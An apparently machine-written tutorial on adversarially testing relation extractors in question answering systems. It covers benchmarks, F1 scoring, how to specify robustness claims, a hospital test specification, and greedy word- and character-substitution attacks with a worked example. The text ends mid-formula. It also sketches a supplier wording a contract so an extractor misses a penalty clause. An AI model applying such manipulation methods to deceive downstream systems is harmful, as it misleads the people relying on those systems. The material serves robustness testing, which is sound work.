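# Using adversarial attacks to test relation extraction in question answering systems

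## How question answering systems use relation extraction, and why wording matters

Relation extraction is the task of determining from a text how two named things are related, if at all. From a sentence saying that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, a relation extractor should produce (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), a triple made of a subject, a relation and an object. A large collection of triples is called a knowledge base, or a knowledge graph when viewed as a network of linked names. The task dates from the 1998 Message Understanding Conference, and its uses now range from biomedical databases to question answering.

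In a question answering system, the relation extractor works in the back-end, the hidden part that finds or stores facts. People can express the same relation in many ways, and an extractor that handles only some of them will record the wrong relation, or none, for some sentences that any reader would understand. In adversarial testing, testers search for such sentences by changing the wording, keeping the relation the same, and checking whether the extractor still finds it.

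### From a sentence to an answer

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, discuss a sentence from a newspaper obituary. It lists Mike Penner's survivors as a brother, John, who is a copy editor at the Times, and "his former wife, Times sportswriter Lisa Dillman". A correct extractor produces six triples from the sentence, including (Mike Penner, spouse, Lisa Dillman) and (Lisa Dillman, title, sportswriter). The label scheme counts former spouses as spouses.

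Suppose a user asks what Penner's wife did for a living. The system first looks for a triple that begins (Mike Penner, spouse, ...) and finds Lisa Dillman. It then looks for (Lisa Dillman, title, ...) and finds "sportswriter". If the extractor has recorded "no relation" between Penner and Dillman, the first lookup returns nothing and the second has no name to start from. If it has recorded "sibling", perhaps because the word "brother" appears nearby, the question about the wife still fails, and a question about Penner's siblings now returns Dillman along with John. A user may notice a missing answer, but can't tell from the results that Dillman is not a sibling.

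The best system in the 2015 round of TAC KBP, a yearly evaluation of knowledge base construction run by the US standards institute NIST, actually failed to recognise the relation between Penner and Dillman. Systems did worst on chained questions in that evaluation. The best combination that Zhang and colleagues built had an F1 score of 35.3 on the first lookup and 17.8 on the second. F1 reflects both how many of a system's answers are right and how many of the right answers it finds, with 100 as the maximum. Mistakes in spotting and identifying names also lower these scores, so errors in relation labels don't account for the whole drop, but a wrong first answer carries over to the second step whatever its cause.

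### Where the extractor sits

Zhang and colleagues use relation extraction to fill a knowledge base from documents. A question answering system makes the same kind of decision when it interprets the user's question, as does a language model when it builds a graph from a document collection.

A question answering system with a finished knowledge base has to work out which stored relation the user is asking about. *Improved Neural Relation Detection for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one request is worded two ways, asking either what TV episodes a person was "the writer of" or what episode "was written by" that person. Both should lead to the relation *episodes_written*. Choosing the relation is harder than in most extraction tasks because a question usually names only one of the two related things (the other is the answer) and the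 list of relations is long. Even a small version of Freebase, a large public knowledge base of the period, had more than 6,000 relation types. In one standard set of questions, 14% of the relations needed for the test never occurred in the training data. Single words can also mislead a system. A question about the show an actor "played" on should match *starring_roles*, but a system that compares word by word may choose *plays_produced*.

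The damage such mismatches do is hard to quantify in general. In *Question Answering on Freebase via Relation Extraction and Textual Evidence*, Xu, Reddy and colleagues (2016) attributed around 50% of their own system's errors to wrong relation predictions and around 15% to picking the wrong entity. Their network had only 3,022 training examples for 461 relations, so the 50% share is weak evidence about systems built since. They also remark that methods of this type are good at producing an answer whether or not it is correct, which is a more lasting concern.

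An error made while filling the knowledge base affects every later answer that relies on the incorrect triple, while an error in processing a question affects only that question's answer.

GraphRAG uses a language model to extract entities and relationships from text. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) designed it in *From Local to Global* to answer questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. The system cuts the documents into chunks and prompts the model to list the important entities in each chunk, the relationships between them, and a short description of each. It merges these into a graph, giving more weight to relationships found several times. It then divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities, and the model summarizes each community. To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each summary and combines the useful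 ones. The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the graph as a set of subject–relationship–object triples, though in the original design each edge also includes free text.

That freedom makes the extractor more flexible and its errors harder to define. In an example from Edge and colleagues, a passage reports that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have now begun trading. In the extracted description, Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public. The model plausibly inferred the end of the ownership, which the passage never mentions. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not be explicit in the text. An edit to a source document can therefore reach the user through an inference that isn't stated in the document, after two rounds of summarising.

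Recent language models extract relations fairly well. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had seven models build graphs from 17 medical articles with no fixed list of relations. Most models averaged about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and they rarely invented content. A language model graded the results, and its scores matched those of human experts in 81% of the cases the experts checked from the first extraction stage. The models differed considerably in what they extracted, so test results for one model do not carry over to another.

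### The task, the datasets and the score

Most attack studies use a narrower version of the task. The extractor receives a sentence with two entity mentions marked, one as the subject and one as the object. It must return one label from a fixed set of relations, or "no relation". In "Baldwin declined further comment, and said JetBlue chief executive Dave Barger was unavailable", the right label for "Baldwin" and "chief executive" is "no relation", although one is a person and the other a job title.

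Strictly speaking, this is relation classification, as *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) points out. A full extractor must also find the entities and filter out the many pairs that have no relation. Deployed systems have to do this extra work, but models tested on benchmarks do not.

SemEval-2010 Task 8, one of two datasets that dominate the attack literature, comes from a competition that Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2019) describe in *SemEval-2010 Task 8*. It has 10,717 examples, 8,000 for training and 2,717 for testing. Each is labelled with one of nine relations, such as cause–effect and content–container, or with "Other". The mentions are common nouns, such as "tea" and "ginseng" in "tea from dried ginseng", which have an entity–origin relation. The labels also give the direction of the relation. *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural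 Networks* (2015) gives the example of a war that resulted in conquests. The correct label is Cause-Effect(e1,e2), while Cause-Effect(e2,e1) would mean that the conquests caused the war.

TACRED, built by Zhang and colleagues, is closer to what a question answering system needs. Its 41 relations concern people and organisations (spouse, employer, city of birth, founder), and its sentences average 36 words, compared with 19 in SemEval. Zhang and colleagues reported 119,474 examples, but the released version has about 106,000. Crowd workers supplied the labels, and many are wrong. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, had trained linguists recheck about 5,000 of the hardest development and test examples and found that more than half needed a new label. On the corrected test set, the average F1 of 49 unchanged models rose from 62.1 to 70.1. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021),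 in *Re-TACRED*, rechecked the whole dataset and judged 23.9% of the labels incorrect. These errors are a serious problem for an attack study, because a model that appears to make a mistake after an edit may have been scored against a label that was already wrong.

F1 combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the relations a model reports that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the relations really present that it reports. Then

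F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is pulled toward the lower of precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues tried a set of handwritten patterns on TACRED that had a precision of 85.3 but a recall of only 23.4, which gives an F1 of 36.8. Their own neural model had a precision of 67.7 and a recall of 63.2, which gives an F1 of 65.4.

By convention, the F1 calculation does not treat "no relation" as a class. In the released TACRED test set, 12,184 of 15,509 examples carry that label, so a model that always predicted it would be right 78.6% of the time but would extract nothing and have an F1 of zero. Mistakes involving the label still affect the score, because reporting a relation where none exists lowers precision and missing a real one lowers recall. TACRED scores pool all examples (micro-averaged F1), whereas the official SemEval score averages the F1 scores of nine relations (macro-averaged F1), which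 gives rare relations equal weight. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

### Four kinds of extractor

The models under attack belong to four families:

- Convolutional networks slide small filters along the sentence and keep the strongest match for each; Zhang and colleagues liken the filters to fuzzy patterns of a few words.
- Recurrent networks, chiefly the type known as LSTM, read the sentence word by word and carry forward a running summary of it.
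- BERT-type models first learn general patterns of language from a very large body of text, represent each word in the light of all the others, and then go through further training on labelled relations.
- Large language models receive the sentence and an instruction, and write out the relation or the whole triple as text.

On TACRED, the convolutional networks of 2017 scored about 60 and the plain LSTM 61.5, while the best pretrained models had reached 71.5 by 2020. Large language models have not made these models obsolete, at least where labelled data exist. Christou and Tsoumakas trained a model with half a billion parameters on seven general benchmarks and measured an average F1 of 83, against 69 for GPT-5.4 and 66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were both given an instruction but no examples. A RoBERTa model, which is a type of BERT model, also beat the two large language models. Newer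 models have since replaced those two, and the scoring counted any label outside the fixed list as wrong, so the comparison mostly shows the value of training for the task.

Even after fine-tuning, large language models do not always match small dedicated extractors. Gajo, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs*, compared fine-tuned language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with a parser of 124 million. The language models did as well as the parser or better on texts with one or two relations. On recipes, which averaged 49 relations each, the parser scored 71.3 and the best language model 60.6. Small dedicated extractors are therefore still a reasonable choice for a back-end, and the older attack results remain relevant.

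### Adversarial examples, and what a test score leaves out

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err without changing the correct label. Haq and colleagues (2021) define this formally for relation extraction in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Sustainable Neural Relationship Classifiers*. Let F be the model and S a sentence it labels correctly, so that F(S) = y. The attacker looks for a new sentence S′ such that F(S′) ≠ y and its similarity in meaning to S is at or above a chosen threshold. Human readers should still label S′ as y. Haq and colleagues also forbid changing the two entity mentions.

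One of their sentences reports that traffic vibrations "caused" the movement of a light. Changing "caused" to "produced" preserves the cause–effect relation, so a model that then returns "Other" has failed. Changing it to "preceded" removes the relation, so the model should change its label. Other substitutions are harder to judge. The linguists who worked with Alt and colleagues gave a sentence containing "a native of Potomac" two labels, city of birth and city of residence, so substituting that phrase for "born in Potomac" may change the correct label even though the two seem equivalent.

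Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. In a black-box attack, the attacker sends sentences to the model and sees only its output, which is a label, sometimes with a confidence score. A white-box attack also uses the model's gradients, which show how strongly each input word affects the output. Black-box attacks suit a tester who can reach the extractor only through a commercial interface, but they may need many calls to the model, and each call takes time and may cost money.

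Haq and colleagues argue that a model with a good test score still needs adversarial testing because test and training sentences usually come from the same process, so a high score is informative only if the world resembles the dataset. SemEval illustrates the problem. Its creators gathered sentences with web searches for set patterns, and they concede that this "invited certain homogeneity", with many content–container examples involving the same few objects, such as boxes and suitcases. A model could score well on these examples by associating suitcases with the label. TACRED is somewhat better protected because its training sentences come from the 2009–2012 evaluations and its test sentences from 2014, but both sets share the same evaluation series, label scheme and annotation method.

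Alt and colleagues looked for such shortcuts directly by sorting the mistakes that most of their models made on the rechecked sentences. In the largest group they illustrate, with 109 cases, the sentence does express the relation the models predicted, but between other people. One sentence reports the detention of "Bruno's wife", Dayana Rodrigues, who was found with the baby of someone called Samudio. The models labelled Rodrigues and Samudio as spouses. The word "wife" is good evidence of a marriage, and in most training sentences it presumably concerned the marked pair. In another case, a man hoped to become an astronaut, and the models recorded astronaut as his title. Alt and colleagues also found that models given the actual names sometimes got the relation right with little access to the rest of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues had guarded against this by replacing each name with a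 marker for its type, such as "person".

A model can label an ordinary test sentence correctly either by connecting the right words to the right people or by using a shortcut. Changing the wording so that the shortcut no longer predicts the correct relation can show which method the model used.

### What makes a system sensitive

Haq and colleagues study how far a change of wording affects relation extraction models because "sensitive automated systems such as question answering" use them at the back-end. Their reasoning is sound, except that it wrongly treats all question answering as sensitive. A system that names the wrong writer of a TV episode has done little harm. Whether an extraction error matters depends on how much harm it causes, whether anyone can see it, and whether a person checks the result before acting on it.

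In access control, for example, organisations write down in ordinary language who may read or change which records, and software enforces a formal version of those rules. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXT2NGAC*, use language models to translate the written rules into the formal version. They warn that misclassifying a single relationship among their 725 policy sentences would be enough to create a security hole silently. If the extractor turns a permission into a prohibition, a member of staff cannot open a file and will probably complain. They call this a fail-closed fault. If it turns a prohibition into a permission, which is a fail-open fault, the wrong people gain access and have no reason to report it. An F1 score would count the two errors equally. Habib and colleagues intend experts to review their system's output.

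Checking extracted relations matters more when they come from reports on computer attacks. An extractor might record from such a report that a certain group uses a certain piece of malware. An analyst who goes back to the original paragraph can catch a wrong link in a few minutes. But if software compiles blocking rules or answers an investigator's questions directly from the triples, nobody has the chance to check, and the error could send a defence team after the wrong group.

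## Choosing the claim to test and the changes to allow

Before running any attack, the tester has to write down a claim about which changes to a sentence the extractor should withstand. A test result is meaningful only in relation to that claim, because unlimited changes can make any extractor fail, while a test that allows almost no change will find few failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without stated conditions, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

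Comparing attacks under different conditions has misled researchers before. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) compared two attacks on text classifiers and found that GeneticAttack's search method did better than the newer TextFooler's when both attacks had the same limits. TextFooler's search had looked better because its published success rate was higher, but it had also allowed replacement words to differ more from the originals.

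### The parts of a claim

A claim about a question answering system has five parts:

- The component under test, which is either the relation extractor alone or the whole system. Testing the extractor alone costs less and shows where an error starts, but only a test of the whole system shows whether the error reaches the user.
- The text that may change, which is either the user's question or a source document.
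- The person who changes it, what that person knows about the model, and how many queries (calls to the model) they can make.
- The kind and size of change.
- The output that must stay the same: the relation label, the whole triple or the final answer. A language model that writes relations as free text may produce "wed to" for one sentence and "spouse of" for the next, so the claim also has to list which outputs count as equal.

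In symbols, let F be the extractor, x a test sentence with the correct label y, and A(x) the set of altered sentences that the claim allows, including x itself. The claim holds for x if F(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). The share of test sentences for which it holds is the worst-case accuracy. Nobody can try every sentence in A(x), so an attack searches part of the set. As long as each altered sentence it tries really belongs to A(x),

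worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

A weak attack makes the extractor look more robust than it is, while an attack that uses changes outside A(x) can make it look less robust. If the claim covers only synonyms, a misspelling that causes an extraction error is worth reporting but does not refute the claim.

### The question or the document

Testing changes to documents matters mainly because a wrong triple keeps causing wrong answers, and the users who receive them never see the sentence responsible. In GraphRAG, relation extraction happens only when the system reads the documents, so rewording the question would test some other part of the system. Changes to questions are easy to make realistic, though, because a tester can often find real examples in the system's logs.

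### Accident or opponent

A claim about a deliberate opponent needs a plausible one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticise much of the research on defences for lacking one. They ask for at least one realistic case to support each set of rules for the attacker. They also treat it as a warning sign if the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without making the model err.

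In many imagined attacks on relation extraction, the attacker doesn't need to fool the extractor. A person who can edit a source document can simply write that one company owns another, and even a perfect extractor will record the falsehood. Tricks of wording are useful only when somebody reads the document first and would catch a false statement. Suppose a supplier's contracts go to a lawyer for approval and then into a question answering system. The supplier might want a penalty clause that the lawyer understands correctly and the extractor misses. The supplier can write any text that doesn't arouse suspicion, which is far more freedom than most attack studies allow, since they usually start from a given sentence and require its content to stay the same.

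The opponent may want the system to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The supplier's attack is targeted, because the supplier benefits only if the system outputs "no relation" for the penalty clause.

Adversarial search is a good way to look for rare failures even when nobody is attacking the system. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Adversarial search can find failures that random sampling misses, but it may also turn up wordings that nobody would write. To learn how often failures occur in practice, a tester needs changes that people made for reasons unrelated to the test, such as edits to Wikipedia articles.

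The claim must also state what the attacker knows. White-box testing is more demanding than black-box testing, and Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. This implication holds only if the white-box attack is strong.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines an attacker partly by computing effort, along with knowledge and constraints. In a black-box test, effort mostly means queries. Li, Hogan and Shang (2024), in *READ*, ran TextFooler against a BERT-type extractor and found that successful attacks took an average of 74 queries on SemEval, 111 on Wiki80 (a dataset with 80 relations from Wikipedia) and 227 on Re-TACRED. A limit of 50 queries would have stopped many of these attacks and made the extractor look more robust. A white-box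 attack in the same study needed only seven or eight queries on average but fooled the extractor less often.

### Characters, words, phrases or sentences

Character edits imitate typing and scanning errors. Haq and colleagues insert a symbol, repeat, delete or swap letters, or substitute a look-alike, as in "b0mbs", and leave the word's first and last letters in place. Readers can usually still recognize the word, so the correct label rarely changes. These edits suit questions that users type in a hurry, but are less suitable for published documents, because an editor or a spelling checker would probably remove them. They are also risky inside names, since some drug names differ by only a few letters.

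Word edits, mostly synonyms, look more natural but are more likely to change the relation. In *Misleading Relation Classifiers by Substituting Words in Texts*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced words with synonyms or narrower terms and asked 12 volunteers to identify the relation in the edited texts. All 12 got it right for 85.3% of the texts, so about one text in seven misled at least one reader. An attack search tends to collect such cases, because an edit that changes the relation is also likely to change the model's label.

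Phrase edits cover differences such as "the writer of" and "was written by", which users often produce. Rewriting the whole sentence best reflects how two people would word the same fact, but it gives the tester the most to check.

Many studies limit the number of words an attack may change. The attacks by Haq and colleagues altered no more than 20% of the words in a sentence, which allows seven changes in a TACRED sentence of average length and three in a SemEval one. Such a limit keeps the altered sentence looking like the original, but it can't guarantee that both express the same relation, since changing a single word, such as "caused" to "preceded", can change the relation.

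Morris and colleagues therefore separate limits on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original text, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. The purpose of the test decides which ones apply. The lawyer must find the supplier's contract grammatical and have no reason to suspect tampering, while a test of hurried typing can drop the grammar limit. For meaning, Morris and colleagues propose asking people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the change preserves it, and requiring an average of at least 4, but relation extraction needs a different question.

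### Why relation extraction differs from sentiment classification

Researchers developed many text attacks on sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a review is positive or negative. A sentiment label describes the whole text, so an edit that preserves the meaning also preserves the label. A relation label describes how two particular mentions in the text are related, so it can stay the same even when the meaning of the sentence changes a great deal.

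*Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (Nolano, Blum and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa". Replacing Leonardo with Barack Obama makes the sentence false, but it still expresses the relation *created*, now between Obama and the painting, and an extractor should return that relation. A judge asked whether the edit preserved the meaning would rightly say no, so a test with rules borrowed from sentiment classification would discard a valid example.

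A question answering system can reasonably refuse to store the claim that Obama painted the Mona Lisa, but a separate check on the plausibility of extracted facts should reject it, rather than the extractor. An extractor that departs from what a sentence says when the claim is implausible will also miss facts that are surprising but true, and users consult new documents partly to find those.

Small edits can also change the relation a sentence expresses. If "He lives in Italy" becomes "He lives in Rome", the correct TACRED label changes from country of residence to city of residence. Nolano and colleagues checked how often this happened when they swapped one type of name for another. For the relations at risk, such as places of birth, death and residence, between 1% and 7% of the altered sentences expressed a similar but different relation. These cases were too few to explain the errors they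 measured, but a test with a strict pass mark would have to exclude such swaps.

### Freezing the names or replacing them

Haq and colleagues don't allow an attack to change the two entity mentions. The task is to find the relation between those two entities, so they consider an attack that alters them meaningless. This rule suits question answering well, because a user who asks about Mike Penner's wife can't get the answer from a sentence about somebody else. Jiang and colleagues freeze all proper nouns as well as the two mentions, because names have fixed forms. For example, "lingo" is a synonym of "language", but substituting it in "natural language processing" would no longer give the name of the field.

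Replacing names can also cause errors when the dataset labels entities incorrectly. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, found wrong entity boundaries or types in more than 10% of TACRED's test examples. One sentence had "his" marked as an organisation, so replacing it with a company name would produce nonsense.

The argument for replacing names is that extractors are known to rely on them, and a test that keeps names fixed can't detect this. An extractor that used only the two names would get a perfect result on such a test, because no edit to the rest of the sentence could change its label. Real extractors are not that extreme, but Li, Hogan and Shang found that names made up 12% of the words in SemEval sentences and 38% of the words that TextFooler changed. On Re-TACRED the difference was much smaller, with names making up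 9% of the words and 13% of those changed.

Their example shows what can go wrong with unrestricted changes. TextFooler turned the football club "Sky Blue" into "Jeez Blue", and the extractor stopped recognising that a player worked for it. A reader can still work out the relation, but no club has that name, so the failure is weak evidence of how the extractor would handle an unfamiliar real one. Unfamiliar names matter because a system in use has to process new people and companies every day, and benchmarks contain few of them. Wang and colleagues counted only 420 different subject names in TACRED's 15,509 test examples, and one company, ShopperTrak, was the subject of 270.

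The case for replacing names is stronger, as long as the tester does it in a separate test. One test should change only the wording and another only the names, because if an attack changes both at once, a failure does not show which change caused it.

Wang and colleagues offer sensible rules for the second test. Each replacement must be a real-world entity of the same type as the original, and the replacements together should be more varied than the names in the dataset. They replace only people and organisations, since swapping miscellaneous entities often breaks the sentence. He, Chu and colleagues (2025) add further safeguards in the benchmark they built for *Rethinking Relation Extraction*. They favour names from which a model can't guess the relation, and they keep the candidate sentence that a language model rates as most natural. They also preserve the share of each relation in the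 test set. An earlier benchmark had removed many "no relation" examples, so a model could raise its score merely by predicting relations more often.

### Labels that change and labels that stay

The failure discussed so far is a label that changes when it should not. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) calls this oversensitivity. The reverse is undersensitivity, where the output stays the same even though the meaning has changed in a way that matters.

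An attack by Haq and colleagues produced a case of oversensitivity. In a sentence about a married couple, it replaced "wife" with "bride" and "husband" with "hubby", and moved one word. The extractor's label changed from "spouse" to "other family member", although the sentence still described a married couple.

One example sentence in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) says that Hanks lived in New York City in 1979. To test for undersensitivity, the researchers hid the words "lived in" and expected the city-of-residence label to disappear. Hiding words leaves an unnatural sentence, so a better test would change "lived in" to "visited". An extractor fails this test if it still returns city of residence. *Automatically Generating Counterfactuals for Relation Classification* (2022) describes the general method, which is to change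 the relation, leave the entities alone, and keep the new sentence sensible and as close to the original as possible.

Welbl and colleagues studied undersensitivity in models that answer questions about a passage. One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, a BERT model gave the right answer with a probability of 98%. The attack then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer". The passage didn't answer the new question, but the model still returned San Mateo, with a probability of 99%.

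The attack swaps a name in the original question x for another of the same type, or a word for another of the same part of speech, and searches for a version x′ that makes the model more confident in its original answer ŷ, so that P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x). Requiring higher confidence rules out cases in which the model keeps its answer but becomes less confident in it. Name swaps succeeded on more than half of the questions. Word swaps succeeded on over 60% with a small search budget and up to 95% with a larger one, so a success rate means little without the budget. When Welbl and colleagues inspected successful attacks by hand, 84% of the name swaps but only 51% of the word swaps had produced valid questions that needed a different answer or had none.

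Replacing a name in a source sentence should change only the name in the triple, not the relation label, but replacing a name in the question should change the answer. A tester whose only rule is "the output must stay the same" will get one of these cases wrong.

An extractor can also be undersensitive to which pair of entities it has to relate. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, give the example "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John". Models correctly link Ed to 1561, but many also record 1561 as John's date of birth. They collected 3,000 real sentences that could cause this kind of error. A model called SpanBERT was right on 89.7% of the pairs where the relation held and 42.5% of those where it did not. They had used a SpanBERT model to find the sentences, which put SpanBERT at a disadvantage, but three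 other models also got only 63% to 65% of the second group right.

A specification should include tests for both oversensitivity and undersensitivity, because an extractor can do well on one test by having the opposite failure. An extractor that keeps its first label after every change does well on oversensitivity, and one that drops its label after the slightest change does well on undersensitivity.

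### A completed specification

Suppose a hospital system answers staff questions about drug interactions. A rented language model reads the hospital's prescribing guidelines and gives each pair of drugs in a sentence one of four labels: "raises the effect of", "lowers the effect of", "must not be given with" or "no interaction stated". The hospital's pharmacists write and edit the guidelines, so outsiders can't tamper with them. The danger is that a pharmacist rewords a guideline and the system drops a warning without alerting anyone.

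| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Component | The relation extractor alone, on a copy cut off from the live system |
| Text that may change | Sentences in the prescribing guidelines; users' questions need a separate test |
| Who changes it | A pharmacist rewording in good faith; the attack stands in for the worst such rewording |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box: the label and its confidence score |
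| Starting point | 600 unaltered sentences that state an interaction, of which the extractor must label at least 570 correctly; the tester draws 500 of the correct ones at random |
| Test 1: wording | Synonyms and rephrasing in up to 20% of the words; drug names, doses and negations frozen; no misspellings; the label must stay the same |
| Test 2: names | Both drugs replaced throughout the sentence by other drugs that the hospital stocks; all other words frozen; the label must stay the same |
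| Test 3: changed meaning | 200 sentences in which a pharmacist has removed or reversed the interaction with the smallest natural edit; the label must change to the new correct one |
| Valid edits | Two pharmacists who have not seen the original must independently choose the expected label |
| Query limit | 300 per sentence in test 1, 200 in test 2, one in test 3 |
| Pass mark | Tests 1 and 2: at most 25 of the 500 labels change in each, and "must not be given with" never becomes "no interaction stated". Test 3: at least 190 of 200 correct |
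| If it fails | A pharmacist checks every interaction before it enters the knowledge base |

The isolated copy matters because test 2 deliberately creates false medical statements. The limit of 300 queries is above the highest average that Li, Hogan and Shang measured for TextFooler. It caps test 1 at 150,000 calls, which would take about 42 hours at one call per second.

The pass mark is strict. The extractor in their study would have missed it by a wide margin, though two pharmacists would have rejected some of the altered sentences that fooled it. If the hospital's extractor also fails, the hospital may be tempted to decide that 10% would have been good enough. Setting both the pass mark and the consequence of failing in advance prevents this.

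## Generating the altered sentences

Once the tester has decided which changes the extractor should withstand, they must find one that makes it fail. Trying every permitted change is impractical. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, calculate that a sentence with W changeable words and T possible replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. With 17 such words and ten replacements for each, that is about 5 × 10^17. Even if an attack may change at most three words, almost 700,000 versions remain, and testing each one takes a query to the extractor.

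### The attack loop

Attacks therefore estimate which words matter most to the model and try those first. Most attacks that edit single words follow these steps:

1. Query the model with the original sentence and note its confidence in the correct label.
2. Rank the words by their importance to that label.
3. Generate replacements or misspellings for the highest-ranked word.
4. Discard any version that breaks a constraint, such as a limit on the number of changed words.
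5. Query the model with each remaining version, and stop if one of them changes the label.
6. Otherwise keep the version with the lowest confidence in the correct label and go back to step 3 with the next word. Give up when the words or the permitted queries run out.

Checking the constraints before querying the model reduces the number of queries, because the tester can usually run the checks on their own computer. The loop is greedy. It keeps the best change at each step and never returns to a word, so it can miss two changes that work only together.

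### A sentence worked by hand

In the invented sentence "In 1998 the chemist Ana Ruiz founded Delmar Labs with money from her brother", the marked mentions are "Ana Ruiz" and "Delmar Labs", and the correct label is "founder of". The attack may change two words, but not the mentions or function words such as "the" and "with". The confidence values are also invented.

| Query | Version sent to the extractor | Confidence in "founder of" | Label returned |
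|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original sentence | 0.91 | founder of |
| 2 | "1998" deleted | 0.90 | founder of |
| 3 | "chemist" deleted | 0.83 | founder of |
| 4 | "founded" deleted | 0.40 | employee of |
| 5 | "money" deleted | 0.85 | founder of |
| 6 | "brother" deleted | 0.88 | founder of |
| 7 | "founded" becomes "established" | 0.86 | founder of |
| 8 | "founded" becomes "launched" | 0.62 | founder of |
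| 9 | "launched" kept; "chemist" becomes "scientist" | 0.55 | founder of |
| 10 | "launched" kept; "chemist" becomes "pharmacist" | 0.41 | employee of |

Queries 2 to 6 produce the ranking. Deleting "founded" lowers the confidence most, by 0.51, and deleting "chemist" lowers it second most, by 0.08. The label changes at query 4, but that doesn't count as a success because the sentence no longer describes what Ruiz did to the company.

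The attack then searches for words to replace "founded". A list of similar words might include "based", which a similarity check should reject without using a query. "Launched" lowers the confidence more than "established", so the attack keeps it and moves on to "chemist". At query 10, the extractor returns "employee of" for a sentence saying that the pharmacist Ana Ruiz launched Delmar Labs. Her profession may have changed, but a reader would still call her the founder. With a limit of nine queries, the attack would have failed, and the tester would have counted the sentence as withstanding it.

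### The attack of Haq and colleagues

Haq and colleagues adapted the loop to relation extraction in 2021 and compared three ways of ranking the words. All three leave out the two entity mentions.

The first is deletion, as in the worked example. For a sentence S with the correct label y, the importance of a word w is

P(w, y) = F_y(S) − F_y(S without w),

where F_y is the model's confidence in y. The method is simple and responds to the particular sentence, but it needs a query for every word it considers. It also judges words by the model's reaction to broken sentences, such as one that begins "In the chemist Ana Ruiz", so part of a drop in confidence may come from the damage to the grammar.

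The second way, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), comes from document search. It gives a high score to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. Haq and colleagues put the test sentences for each relation into a document of their own, which gives nine documents for SemEval. For a word w in document d,

tf(w, d) = (occurrences of w in d) / (total words in d)

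idf(w) = log(N / df(w))

TF-IDF(w, d) = tf(w, d) × idf(w),

where N is the number of documents and df(w) is the number that contain w. Suppose "caused" makes up 3% of the words in the cause–effect document and occurs in two of the nine documents. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.03 × log(9/2), or about 0.045. The word "the" occurs in all nine, so its score is zero however frequent it is. To attack a cause–effect sentence, the program looks up its words in the cause–effect list and starts with the highest-scoring one.

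The ranking needs no queries, but it is the same for every sentence with a given relation, so "caused" stays near the top even if it links two things other than the marked pair. Prepositions are a bigger problem. Haq and colleagues allow attacks on words such as "from" and "by" because they can affect the label. But "from" probably occurs in all nine documents, which would give it a score of zero even in a sentence about where something came from.

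The third way combines the two. The program uses the TF-IDF list first and deletes words one at a time only if the list doesn't supply enough important words.

The attack alters the chosen word with either character edits or word edits. The five character edits (inserting, repeating, swapping, deleting or replacing a character) produce misspellings such as "res ulted", "proffessor" and "atteNded".

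The program generates all five versions and keeps the one that leaves the model least confident in the correct label. In a sentence about an airstrike that resulted in explosions, replacing "resulted" with "res ulted" and "bombs" with "b0mbs" changed the label from cause–effect (92.3% confidence) to "Other" (73.4%).

At the word level, the attack can replace a word with a synonym, swap it with a neighbouring word, or repeat it. It repeats only unimportant words, because repeating an important one could make the model more confident in the correct label. Swapped and repeated words, like misspellings, would not suit the hospital's first test.

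Synonyms come from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Haq and colleagues use vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms, but some replacements are still poor. In one example, a sentence about a paper "constructed from" part of a thesis is changed to say "manufactured against". The model's label changes from entity–origin to product–producer, but "against" is not a synonym of "from", and it's doubtful that the new sentence still describes an origin.

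A similarity check is supposed to stop such changes. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the original and altered sentences into vectors p and q, and the attack computes the cosine of the angle between them:

Sim(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖).

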